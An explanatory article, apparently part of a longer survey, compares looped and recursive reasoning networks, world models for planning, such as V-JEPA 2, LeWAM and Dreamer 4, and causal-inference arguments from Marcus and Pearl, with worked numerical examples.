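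TRM solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles, compared with 55.0% for HRM. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion weights, solved none of the Sudokus and 15.8% of ARC-AGI-1. The TRM paper won the $50,000 first prize for papers in ARC Prize 2025.

However, the comparison with language models is not quite fair. A separate TRM is trained for each kind of puzzle and can do nothing else. For ARC, its training data includes altered copies of the test puzzles' example pairs, while a language model normally sees a puzzle for the first time when it has to solve it. Leading language models have since scored far higher than TRM on ARC-AGI-2.

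Gao and colleagues returned to a design close to the Universal Transformer, with one state and no hierarchy. They attribute the success of HRM and TRM mainly to repetition and to strong nonlinear functions within each layer. Their Universal Reasoning Model (URM) applies its four layers eight times in each of up to 16 outer loops, for at most 512 layer applications. They also added a short convolution, which mixes each position with its neighbour, to the part of the layer that otherwise treats positions separately. URM solved 53.8% of ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% of ARC-AGI-2 with one attempt per puzzle.

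Jolicoeur-Martineau had found that TRM did much worse with one state than with two. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, got round this with a running average:

s ← (1 − a) × s + a × f(s + x),

leaving out a rescaling of s. The rate a differs from column to column. Where a = 1, each call replaces the old content completely, and where a = 1/49, each call keeps 98% of it. The model reads its answer only from the slower half of the columns, so a passing idea has to survive many calls before it affects the answer. The update closely resembles the LSTM's, with fixed numbers in place of learned gates. At its best, this version solved 92.1% of Sudoku-Extreme, against 88.3% for a TRM that the same researchers had tuned.

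### Training without storing every step

Ordinary training works backwards through a computation, so the computer has to keep the output of every layer until the correction signal returns to it. TRM's state for one Sudoku puzzle holds 81 × 512 = 41,472 numbers. Storing that state after each of the 672 layer applications, for a training batch of 768 puzzles, would take about 21 billion numbers, or 86 gigabytes at four bytes each. But Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the Sudoku model on a single graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory.

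TRM avoids most of this storage in two ways. First, after each improvement step, training compares the answer with the correct one, adjusts the weights, and passes y and z to the next step with no record of how they were computed. The network thus learns to improve whatever half-finished state it receives. Second, within each step, TRM runs the first two of the three cycles without storing anything and sends the correction signal back through the third cycle only. TRM therefore stores 14 layers instead of 672, which takes about 1.8 gigabytes by the same count.

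HRM stored even less, only the last call of each of its two networks. Its justification came from the mathematics of fixed points. Suppose a loop has settled, so that another round changes nothing: z* = f(z*). Then the exact effect of the weights θ on z* is

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ × ∂f/∂θ,

where J measures how strongly the output of f responds to a change in z, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + J + J² + …, as long as J is small enough for the series to converge, and HRM kept only the first term. Jolicoeur-Martineau objected that HRM applies this formula after only four calls, when the state is still changing. TRM needs no fixed point, and sending the signal through the whole last cycle instead of the last calls raised its Sudoku score from 56.5% to 87.4%. A variant that used a solver to find the fixed point trained more slowly and did worse.

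A second output estimates whether the current answer is right. To save time during training, TRM moves to a new puzzle when this estimate passes one half, but in testing it always runs all 16 steps. HRM, which used a similar rule, averaged fewer than two steps per Sudoku during training.

URM skips storage for the first two of its eight inner loops. Gao and colleagues got the best results that way and suspect that signals from early loops mostly add noise.

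All of these methods need the complete correct answer for comparison. TRM also gives a single answer to each question, which suits a Sudoku better than a situation with several reasonable courses of action.

### Looped language models

A language model can loop in the same way while it works out each next word. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, write the general form as

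e = P(x), z ← R(W(z, e)) repeated T times, output = C(z).

P is a group of layers that reads the text once, R is the block that repeats, and C is a group of layers that turns the final state into a prediction. Before each round, W mixes P's output e back into the state, so the state does not have to retain the whole text from one round to the next.

Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025, uses this design. Its repeating block has four layers. In training, the number of loops varies at random, and the correction signal goes back through at most the last eight loops. Ouro, by Zhu and colleagues, is simpler. It repeats its entire stack of layers without mixing the text back in, and it learns to predict the next word after every loop, so it can stop early.

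Huang and colleagues built small versions of both with 28 stored layers and the same amount of computation, which gives these depths next to those of the puzzle networks:

| Design | Layers stored | Layers applied in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 8 | 384 per puzzle |
| TRM | 2 | 672 per puzzle |
| URM | 4 | 512 per puzzle |
| Ouro style | 28 | 28 × 4 = 112 per word |
| Huginn style | 28 | 8 + 12 × 8 + 8 = 112 per word |

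The Huginn style did better on all ten of their tests. A larger model of this type stored 75% fewer weights than an ordinary network with 112 separate layers, though both did the same amount of computation. A looped model therefore saves memory, and its extra rounds cost as much time as extra layers would. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, report Huginn's results on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the likeliest ending for a short passage:

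| Loops | Score | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58.5% | 726 |
| 16 | 64.7% | 380 |
| 32 | 65.2% | 201 |

The last doubling of the number of loops halves the speed and raises the HellaSwag score by half a percentage point. HellaSwag may not need long chains of steps, so we can't learn much from this result about how loops help with problems that do.

A model that always loops four times also has a fixed depth, even if that depth is 112, so the TC⁰ limit still applies to it. The theorems guarantee more power only if the number of loops grows with the size of the problem. In *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026), the user can set the number of loops within the range used in training. Other designs let the model decide. Huginn can stop when another loop barely changes its prediction, and Ouro can stop when its estimated stopping probabilities add up to a threshold. According to Le and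 colleagues, however, the published Ouro code picks an early prediction but still runs the remaining loops, so stopping early saves no computation.

The secrecy of AI companies also makes it hard to tell whether the leading commercial models loop internally. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026 that multi-layer transformers were at the core of essentially all large language models in use, and that most modern ones reasoned in writing. Neither statement rules out looping. The looped language models with published designs are fairly small compared with DeepSeek R1. Ouro comes in versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights.

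### Latent loops and written reasoning compared

Written reasoning needs one full pass through the network per token, and the passes have to happen in order. Each step also passes on little information, since a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A loop passes on thousands of numbers for every position and updates all input positions at once. For problems like the railway, this could mean eleven rounds instead of a thousand written steps.

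Written steps have the advantage of staying in the model's input, while a loop keeps overwriting its own state. This is one reason Merrill and Sabharwal's looped transformer needs blank tokens as working space. Le and colleagues point out something similar in another proof, in which m loops reproduce m written steps. That construction also adds m positions and widens the network, so the loops alone do not account for its power.

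Training a network that loops also takes more computation. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites a report that training a recurrent model can take as much computation as training a feedforward model ten times its size. The paper describes models that reason in latent states as fragile and hard to optimise. Written reasoning is easier to begin training, because a model trained on text can already write out some steps, which reinforcement learning can then improve.

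Reinforcement learning can improve looped models too. Le and colleagues describe a method called RLTT that applies the reward for a finished response to the predictions from every loop instead of only the last. It raised an Ouro model's accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 71.6% to 86.0%. That model also wrote out its reasoning, so designers can combine looping with written reasoning.

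People can read written reasoning. If a model plans the courier's route badly, a person can find the line where it miscalculated the waiting time, and a program can check that line. A latent state is a table of numbers, which people can't read in the same way. TRM and Ouro are partial exceptions, since TRM's y can be decoded into a grid after every cycle and Ouro can give its best guess at the next word after every round. An observer can watch these answers change but cannot see why they changed. Written reasoning can also be incomplete, because a model rewarded for its final answer can leave out some of what led to it.

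Repetition also does not explain how a network learns the correct step to repeat. HRM and TRM learn their steps from finished solutions, and Huginn and Ouro learn theirs from text. If a network's step uses the grip of a dry road, the network will predict too short a stopping distance on the icy street, however many times it repeats the step.

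## The view that machines must learn what their actions do

Researchers who build world models think a network will keep getting the icy street wrong until it has learned from what cars do when they brake on ice. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton are two of the best-known defenders of this view. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company that builds world models. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They recommend different remedies, but both think language models learn about the wrong thing.

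### Learning from words or from results

In a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, LeCun said that almost no AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, which he called "a very bad way to produce an action" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). His slides for the lecture, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), distinguish agents that map a state straight to an action from agents that plan with a world model. He put agents based on language models in the first group.

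LeCun expects little from text partly because of a calculation. A language model trains on about 3 × 10¹³ tokens of 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two million fibres of the optic nerves carry roughly one byte a second each, which comes to 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes, slightly more than the model's total. But much of what the eye sends repeats what it sent a moment earlier, so the byte count exaggerates how much the child can learn from it. The calculation also supports learning from video, but a child who only watches is not yet learning from actions.

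Sutton's objection is more directly about actions. In *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel in September 2025 that a world model would make it possible to predict what will happen, whereas language models "have the ability to predict what a person would say". Someone who predicts what will happen can wait and see whether it does. Sutton thinks a language model in conversation has no such check, because it has no goal that would make one reply right and another wrong.

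Sutton and LeCun both make an exception for reasoning with symbols. Sutton said that finding a proof is like ordinary planning, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. In *AI for the Real World*, LeCun told Gamble, whose investment fund has a stake in AMI Labs, that language models work well for code and mathematics because reasoning there consists of manipulating symbols. This is a large exception, since much work is now done on computers.

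LeCun and Sutton disagree about rewards. In his slides, LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning, and to use reinforcement learning only for corrections when a plan does not produce the predicted outcome. Sutton wants a machine to keep learning from its own stream of actions, sensations and rewards for as long as it runs.

An invented example shows why records of other people's actions can mislead. In 10,000 recorded approaches to a crossing, drivers brake hard 100 times because somebody has stepped out, and 10 of those approaches end in a collision. The other 9,900 produce 5 collisions. A network that learns only which events usually follow which will estimate that a collision is about 200 times as likely after hard braking as otherwise, even though the drivers brake to avoid one. Yuan and Chua (2026), in *Situation Perception*, describe this as the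 difference between what an agent expects to observe and what it expects to happen if it intervenes.

The recordings become much more useful if they also show what the driver saw, because the network can then compare approaches in which somebody had stepped out. But if every driver brakes in that situation, the recordings contain no example of what happens when a driver doesn't, so somebody has to try not braking, preferably in a simulator.

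### Can a language model predict outcomes?

Patel replied to Sutton that a language model will predict what a user will say next if asked. Sutton answered that the model would not be surprised if the user said something else, and would not change as a result. Patel pointed out that models often notice partway through their written reasoning that an approach is failing and switch to another.

They were partly arguing about different abilities. A model may predict outcomes well even if it learns nothing from its mistakes after release. Sutton is right that an ordinary model's weights stay fixed while people use it. His claim that it cannot predict what will happen is weaker, because text is full of actions and their results. In a log of a computer session, for example, the line after a command is the computer's response, not something a person chose to say. A network that learns to predict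 such lines is learning what commands do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, notes that in language models the same model chooses actions and serves as the world model.

Developers have also trained language models specifically to predict the effects of actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) lists examples including WebWorld, which simulates websites, and systems that express their predictions as program code.

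Even without such training, a language model can do fairly well. *Looped World Models* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on ScienceWorld, a text game in which the player carries out school science experiments. The models had to predict the game's response after a run of five actions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got the text exactly right 47.2% of the time. That is far from reliable, but it doesn't fit LeCun's statement to Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions.

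Good predictions may still add little. WebDreamer is an agent for websites that uses a language model as its world model. In the version described in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), the agent proposes three actions, and the language model writes three simulated continuations of each. A second prompt rates every continuation ten times, with 1 for success, 0.5 for being on the right track and 0 otherwise, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. Choosing one action therefore takes 90 ratings. The paper reports little benefit when the agent already had a tutorial for its task. A tutorial already contains the next step, so prediction has less to add.

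### Planning with a learned model

Most systems of the kind LeCun favours have four parts. An encoder E turns a camera image x into a list of numbers z = E(x), the latent state. A predictor P takes this state and an action and returns an estimate of the next state. An objective measures how far a predicted state is from the goal, and a search looks for the actions that make this distance small. V-JEPA 2, a system from Meta, uses the objective

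energy(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖,

where s is the position of the robot's gripper, z_g is the encoded picture of the goal, and the double bars add up the absolute differences between the two lists. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, compute P for several steps by feeding each predicted state back in with the next action. LeCun's slides add guardrail costs to the objective, which penalise plans that pass through unsafe states on the way to the goal.

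A small case can be worked by hand. A robot has to move a trolley along a rail and leave it standing still at a mark 2 m away. The encoder reduces the picture to the trolley's position x and speed v, so the start is (0, 0) and the goal is (2, 0). For each second the robot can push forwards (a = 2), do nothing (a = 0) or pull back (a = −2). The predictor, which would normally be a network, is

x′ = x + v + a/2, v′ = v + a,

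and the objective is |x − 2| + |v|. With three choices in each of two seconds, there are nine plans:

| First second | Then push | Then do nothing | Then pull back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, reaching (1, 2) | 6 | 3 | **0** |
| Do nothing, staying at (0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Pull back, reaching (−1, −2) | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The best plan is to push and then pull back, which stops the trolley exactly at the mark. A robot that looked only one second ahead would never choose this plan. Pushing gives a cost of 3 after one second, because the trolley is then moving, while doing nothing gives 2. The robot would therefore do nothing, and it would make the same choice every second after that.

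Suppose the wheels slip, and after the first push the trolley is at 0.5 m and moving at 1 m/s. If the robot kept to its plan and pulled back, the trolley would end the next second still at 0.5 m and rolling backwards. So planners of this kind usually carry out only the beginning of a plan, look at the result and plan again. From this state, the two best plans both start by letting the trolley roll.

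Ten steps would give 59,049 plans, and a real robot's actions are not limited to three. V-JEPA 2 therefore draws many action sequences from a bell curve, keeps those with the lowest energy, shifts and narrows the curve to fit them, and repeats this several times. If the predictor is a network, another method is to calculate how a small change in each action would change the plan's energy, and adjust the actions to lower it.

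### What should the model predict?

World models differ most in what they have to get right during training.

The oldest approach in deep learning is to train a model to reconstruct what it observes. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one network to compress each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers and redraw the frame from that list. A recurrent network learned to predict the next list from the current one and the player's action. They could then train a small controller entirely inside the "dream" that these networks generated. The Dreamer systems, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, developed the idea further, typically by training on the combined error in predicting the picture, the reward and whether the game continues. Pictures provide a lot to learn from, even when rewards are rare. People can also inspect the predicted pictures, although researchers disagree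 about whether video generators learn any physics.

LeCun objects that most of a picture can't be predicted. If somebody lets go of a pen standing on its end, we can easily predict that it will fall but not in which direction. He told Gamble that he had spent about ten years failing to predict video pixel by pixel.

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, predicts only the reward, the value (how well things are likely to go from there) and the policy (which moves are promising) from its latent state, and never reconstructs its input. It uses these predictions to search a tree of possible moves, and it mastered board games and Atari games without being told the rules. The latent state only has to hold what affects the score, so a new goal may require information that the state has dropped. MuZero also needs a reward, which unlabelled video does not provide.

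The approach LeCun prefers is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It encodes the next picture as well and trains the predictor to match the result:

error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(x′)‖.

The encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable, such as the direction of the pen's fall, and keep the fact that it falls. But it can also leave out everything. If E gives the same list of numbers for every picture, the predictor can get zero error by repeating that list. This is called representational collapse. A planner using such a model would rate every plan as reaching the goal perfectly.

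Researchers prevent collapse in two main ways. V-JEPA 2 takes its targets from a second encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's. Training doesn't update this second encoder directly. A constant output would still give zero error, but in practice training doesn't settle on one. The other way is to penalise collapse directly. SIGReg projects the latent states of a batch of pictures onto many random directions and tests whether the values along each direction form a standard bell curve. Identical states give a single spike instead, so they incur a large penalty.

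*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. The researchers used a linear formula to estimate the block's position from a model's latent state. For LeWorldModel, an earlier JEPA by a group that included LeCun, the formula explained 95% of the variation in position with SIGReg and none without it. For Fu and colleagues' own model, it still explained 88% without SIGReg, because that model also learns to predict the actions in its training data, which it could not do if all its states were the same.

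LeCun's point about irrelevant detail has some support. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) added two distractors that didn't affect the task, a moving dot and a sliding bar, to the Push-T pictures. A linear formula could recover 79% of the variation in these distractors from the states of one reconstruction-based model, but none from those of their own JEPA model. The JEPA model's states also held more information about the task itself (81% against 64%). In a task that involved lifting an object, though, the reconstruction-based model held more information about the task (56% against 42%), despite also recording the distractors. According to Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026), which announces a version of Dreamer without reconstruction, earlier attempts to do without it had consistently done worse on hard tests.

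### Results on robots

Assran and colleagues, who included LeCun, trained V-JEPA 2's encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, with no actions attached. The network's task was to fill in hidden patches of each clip in representation space. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million weights on under 62 hours of video from robot arms. Each action is a list of seven numbers that describes how the gripper moved, turned and opened or closed between two frames. They tested the system on arms in two laboratories that had contributed nothing to the training data. For comparison they used Octo, a model that maps pictures directly to actions and that they adapted to the same robot data. The table gives averages over ten trials in each laboratory:

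| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move a held box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

The predictive model clearly does better here, although some of its advantage may come from its encoder's training on a million hours of video, which Octo did not have.

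The comparison with Cosmos, a video generator that Assran and colleagues also adapted to the robot, supports the case for predicting in representation space. On the same graphics card, Cosmos took 4 minutes to evaluate 800 candidate actions, while V-JEPA 2 evaluated 8,000 in 16 seconds, about 150 times as fast per candidate. Cosmos also failed every attempt to pick something up and put it down elsewhere.

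V-JEPA 2 planned only one step ahead in that comparison, the same short-sighted planning that left the trolley standing. It could move objects because people divided the task into stages, giving it a picture of the object in the gripper, another of the object near its destination, and a third of the finished result. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. The system learned the effects of small movements, but people did most of what we would ordinarily call planning.

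The LeWAM system of Fu and colleagues is much smaller, with about 17 million weights, and learns its encoder, its predictor and a policy that proposes actions together. Its training error is the sum of the errors in predicting the next latent state and the actions, plus the SIGReg penalty. To plan, it samples action sequences from its policy, predicts where each would lead, and adjusts them to bring the predicted state closer to the goal. It then carries out the first five actions and plans again.

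On simulated tasks with a lot of contact between objects, LeWAM's average success rate was 89.7%, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPA planners. On four tasks with the goal 100 steps away, it succeeded 46.2% of the time, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel. LeWAM also made about 32 times as many plans per second.

It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from predicting consequences. On four tasks, the policy reached 86.7% without planning. On Push-T, planning added 14.7 percentage points. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from a network that maps states straight to actions, which is the kind of agent LeCun criticises. But learning to predict may have helped train the encoder the policy relies on. On physical robots, Fu and colleagues tested only the policy, which succeeded in 33.3% of trials, compared with 38.9% for Diffusion Policy, an established imitation-learning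 method.

### Learning inside the model

The latest main version of Dreamer does its searching in advance. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play, without interacting with the game during training. First, a network with two billion weights learned to predict the next frames from the player's mouse and keyboard actions. Second, it learned to imitate the recorded players and to predict rewards. Third, reinforcement learning improved the policy on games that the world model generated.

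Collecting a diamond in Minecraft takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, one of the last steps before a diamond, in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent trained to imitate the same players, based on Gemma 3, a general model of language and images, made the pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4's improvement over imitation was greatest at the hardest steps, where a policy has the most to gain from practice.

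Hafner and colleagues trained the predictor on randomly chosen stretches of play, because one trained only on successful stretches would tend to predict success. They also left the current task out of its input, so that it could not predict a diamond merely because the player was looking for one.

To test the world model's predictions, a person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall, and succeeded at 14. In Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, the person succeeded at 5. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis filled in large structures that nobody had built. Its pictures followed what players usually do next rather than what this player had done.

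A result in the same paper qualifies Sutton's view. When Hafner and colleagues gave the predictor the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it gained 85% of the benefit of having them all on one measure of picture accuracy, and the full benefit on another. V-JEPA 2 also worked with a similar or much smaller proportion of action data. A network can apparently learn most of what it needs by watching, as long as it also has a modest number of examples that connect actions to results. But these examples came from people, not from the network's own attempts.

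### How small errors grow

A predictor that looks far ahead has to use its own output as input, so each step starts from the mistakes of the previous ones. Suppose it misplaces an object by 1 cm at every step, and the situation multiplies any existing error by a factor g. After n steps the error is

1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹ centimetres.

| Situation | 1 step | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
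| g = 0.9, such as a ball settling in a bowl | 1 cm | 6.5 cm | 9.3 cm | 9.9 cm |
| g = 1, such as a box on a level table | 1 cm | 10 cm | 25 cm | 50 cm |
| g = 1.1, such as a pen beginning to fall | 1 cm | 16 cm | 98 cm | 11.6 m |

At V-JEPA 2's four frames a second, 50 steps take 12.5 seconds. Lu and colleagues write that such errors accumulate exponentially. That is true only in the last row, but that row includes collisions and falls, which are often what a planner most needs to predict.

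Searching makes a model's errors more harmful, because the planner picks whichever plan looks best, and a plan can look good simply because the model is wrong about it. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true score of 5, where lower is better, and the model's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be about 1.8. With only ten plans it would be about 3.5, so the larger search produces a larger error. Hegde and colleagues found that planning over raw actions failed with models that had learned from about 200 human demonstrations per task, and they suspect this is why. They instead search only among actions that their policy, which imitates the demonstrations, would produce. This keeps the planner to actions similar to those the predictor was trained on, but it also stops the planner from finding anything very unlike the demonstrations.

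Other remedies limit how far errors build up. V-JEPA 2's predictor is trained to predict two steps in a row, using its first output as the input for the second. Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to past frames when it generates new ones, which makes it less sensitive to small flaws in its own output. Replanning after every few actions replaces the predicted state with an observed one, so errors build up only over the length of a plan.

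Replanning doesn't help if the right first action depends on something far ahead. For this, LeCun proposes a hierarchy of models, using the example of a person travelling from his office in New York to Paris. A high-level model predicts in a few large steps that a taxi leads to the airport and a flight leads to Paris. Each large step becomes the goal for a more detailed model below it. The person does not predict every movement, which at four steps a second would take 172,800 steps for a twelve-hour journey. Fu and colleagues list this kind of planning as future work.

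### Loops inside a world model

Lu and colleagues combined world models with the looped networks that repeat the same layers. Their model has two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop moves from one action to the next. Between actions, an inner loop refines the predicted state:

h ← A·h + B·e + R(h, e).

Here e encodes the current state and action, R is a block of transformer layers, and A and B are tables of weights. A small gate can end the inner loop early, so a simple event such as an object in free flight needs fewer rounds than a collision.

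Every entry on the diagonal of A lies between 0 and 1, and the others are zero. Lu and colleagues argue that this keeps long predictions stable. It prevents A alone from making the state grow without limit, but R has no such restriction. Stable predictions can also be wrong, for example when a model always predicts that nothing will change.

On ScienceWorld, Lu and colleagues' model of about a billion weights predicted the exact text in 68.4% of cases, against 47.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Their model had trained on this kind of task, while Claude worked from a prompt. They write that their model is more than 100 times smaller than Claude, but Anthropic does not publish the size of its models. Their main results come from text games and compare a looped model with ordinary language models, so it is unclear whether the loops caused the difference. The tests included no collisions or objects in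 free flight. Lu and colleagues say they deliberately left out some of their existing results.

### What AMI Labs has made public

AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). LeCun's slides describe agents that remember, plan at several levels and accomplish new tasks without training for them. AMI Labs has named broad areas of interest, including industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare. In September 2026 its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, who also worked on V-JEPA 2, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even some partners and suppliers of world model companies don't know exactly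 what the companies are working on.

The methods behind the plan are much more open. LeCun's slides list V-JEPA, SIGReg and several related techniques as the work of AMI team members. The team members have published all of these, so researchers elsewhere can build on them, as Hegde and colleagues at NVIDIA did. But much of this work predates the company, including V-JEPA 2, which came out of Meta. The slides include planning results for LeWorldModel, which LeWAM has since outperformed in simulation, but none for an agent that plans at several levels. At Brown, LeCun said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

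## The view that networks need built-in objects, causes and rules

A world model learns the effects of actions from examples, but a set of examples usually fits more than one explanation. Records of cars braking on dry roads fit both the rule "brakes take 7 m/s off the speed every second" and the rule "braking depends on how well the tyres grip the surface". The two rules give different predictions only when the road surface changes. Many researchers influenced by cognitive science, or by symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules, think people choose well between such explanations because they expect the world to contain objects, causes and general rules. These researchers want to build similar assumptions into networks.

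### What a player learns from a game

Lake and colleagues contrast pattern recognition with model building, in which the learner builds a model of how things behave and can use it to explain what it sees, imagine what could have happened instead, and plan. Their main example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must reach it before time runs out.

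DQN, a DeepMind network from 2015, used reinforcement learning to map screen images to moves. It played the Atari game Frostbite for 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the professional player used as the human benchmark, and scored less than 10% of what that player did. Later versions reached as high as 96%, but one of them was still below 3.5% after two hours of play, compared with about 1.5% for random moves. Two of the researchers who made this comparison watched a couple of minutes of video and matched the professional within 20 minutes of practice.

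Lake and colleagues also imagined changing the game's goal, for example to getting as close as possible to 300 points without going over, or to touching every floe exactly once. A person can try a new goal straight away, but DQN would need retraining because its network had learned little about the game beyond which moves earn points.

One reviewer objected that people come to Frostbite with years of experience, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues replied that this was their point. They left open whether the early knowledge is innate or learned, which weakens the case for building it in, because a network might first learn it from text or video. A user can now give a language model a new goal in a sentence. General methods also learn much faster than they did. EfficientZero, a 2021 descendant of MuZero, reached a median of 116% of human scores across a set of Atari games after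 two hours of play on each, with no built-in notion of an object. Little can be inferred about any one game from a median, though, and Frostbite is among the hard ones.

### A rule that covers unseen cases

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, studied a much simpler failure in 1998. As he explains in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, he trained networks to copy binary numbers that all ended in the same digit. The networks copied most new numbers with that ending correctly, but failed when the last digit was different.

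The reason is easy to see in a network with one layer of weights. After each example, training changes the weight between input digit i and output digit j by

change = learning rate × error(j) × input(i).

If the last input digit is 0 in every example, training never changes the weights leading from it. However many of these examples the network gets, it never learns how to treat a 1 in that place, and it learns to output 0 as the last digit. Given 1011, it is likely to output 1010.

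A person would guess that the rule is to repeat the input, whatever it is. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), Marcus uses the equation x = y + 2 to explain what such a rule needs. The letter y is a variable, attaching the value 5 to it is binding, and adding 2 is an operation. The equation works for values of y that nobody has tried because it doesn't mention any particular value. Marcus thinks the human mind relies on variables, binding and operations for language and reasoning, and that AI needs them alongside deep learning.

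However, the examples don't prove the person right, because "copy the other digits and finish with 0" also fits them. The person prefers a rule that treats all the digits alike, and an engineer can give a network the same preference by making it use one set of weights for every digit. What it learns about copying a 1 in the first place then applies to the last place as well. The failure Marcus found therefore depends on the network's design, although he says that networks still break down outside their training data. Sutskever makes a milder version of this criticism when he says that models generalise much worse than people.

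### The warning lights

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Judea Pearl (2018) bases an argument about data on three levels of question. Association questions are about what we see, such as how often accidents happen when a road's warning lights are on, written P(accident | lights on). Intervention questions are about what we do, such as how often accidents would happen if somebody switched the lights off, written P(accident | do(lights off)). Counterfactual questions are about something that already happened, such as whether an accident that took place with the lights on would have happened if they had been off.

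Pearl's claim is that data from one level cannot, in general, answer questions from a higher one. Invented records of 1,000 hours on such a road show why:

| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Lights on | 120 hours | 280 hours |
| Lights off | 30 hours | 570 hours |

The lights are on 40% of the time. Accidents occur in 30% of the hours with lights on and 5% of the hours with lights off, or 15% of all hours.

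To calculate what happens if somebody switches the lights off, we need a structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define this as a set of unobserved background variables with their probabilities, a set of observed variables, and a function for each observed variable that computes its value from the others. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a fixed value and leaves the rest alone. Two quite different models fit the records:

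- **Fog.** There is fog 40% of the time, which nobody records. The lights come on when there is fog. The chance of an accident is 30% in fog and 5% otherwise.
- **Glare.** A timer turns the lights on at random 40% of the time. They dazzle drivers, so the chance of an accident is 30% when they are on and 5% otherwise.

Both models produce exactly the table above. Now fix the lights at "off". In the fog model the fog is still there, so accidents occur in

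0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%

of hours, as before. In the glare model they fall to 5%. A method that sees only the records must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them. Another million hours would only measure the same four numbers more precisely.

If somebody had recorded the weather, and the lights had sometimes been off in fog, Pearl's adjustment formula would give the answer:

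P(accident | do(off)) = the sum over weather z of P(accident | off, z) × P(z).

But the formula is correct only if nothing else affects both the lights and the accidents. Pearl points out that, in this case, the data cannot confirm or refute that assumption.

An experiment can show how the lights affect the accident rate but leave open whether a particular accident would have happened without them. Suppose that switching the lights on and off at random gives accidents in 30% of hours with the lights on and 5% with them off. Perhaps 5% of hours would have an accident either way, and another 25% only with the lights on. Or perhaps the lights also prevent some accidents, so that 30% of hours would have an accident only with the lights on and a different 5% only with them off. Both cases fit the results, but in the first the lights are to blame for five out of six of the accidents that happen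 when they are on, and in the second for all of them.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such gaps are normal. For almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level cannot settle every question at higher levels. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows how large the gap can be. It constructs systems of n variables in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every question about observations, but answering the questions about interventions takes a number of bits proportional to n². Ten times as many variables therefore require about a hundred times as many bits.

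None of this is specific to neural networks. A person or a logic program with only those four numbers could not tell fog from glare either. A learner can still guess well without contradicting the theorem. Somebody who knows what warning lights are usually for will suspect fog, but that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the table.

### Reading about experiments and doing them

Text is one source of this information. A network that reads "the council switched the lights off in randomly chosen weeks, and accidents stayed the same" has received the result of an intervention. When Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl about ChatGPT in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl said he had had to reconsider his proof. He said the restrictions of the hierarchy no longer held because text may contain information from its second and third levels.

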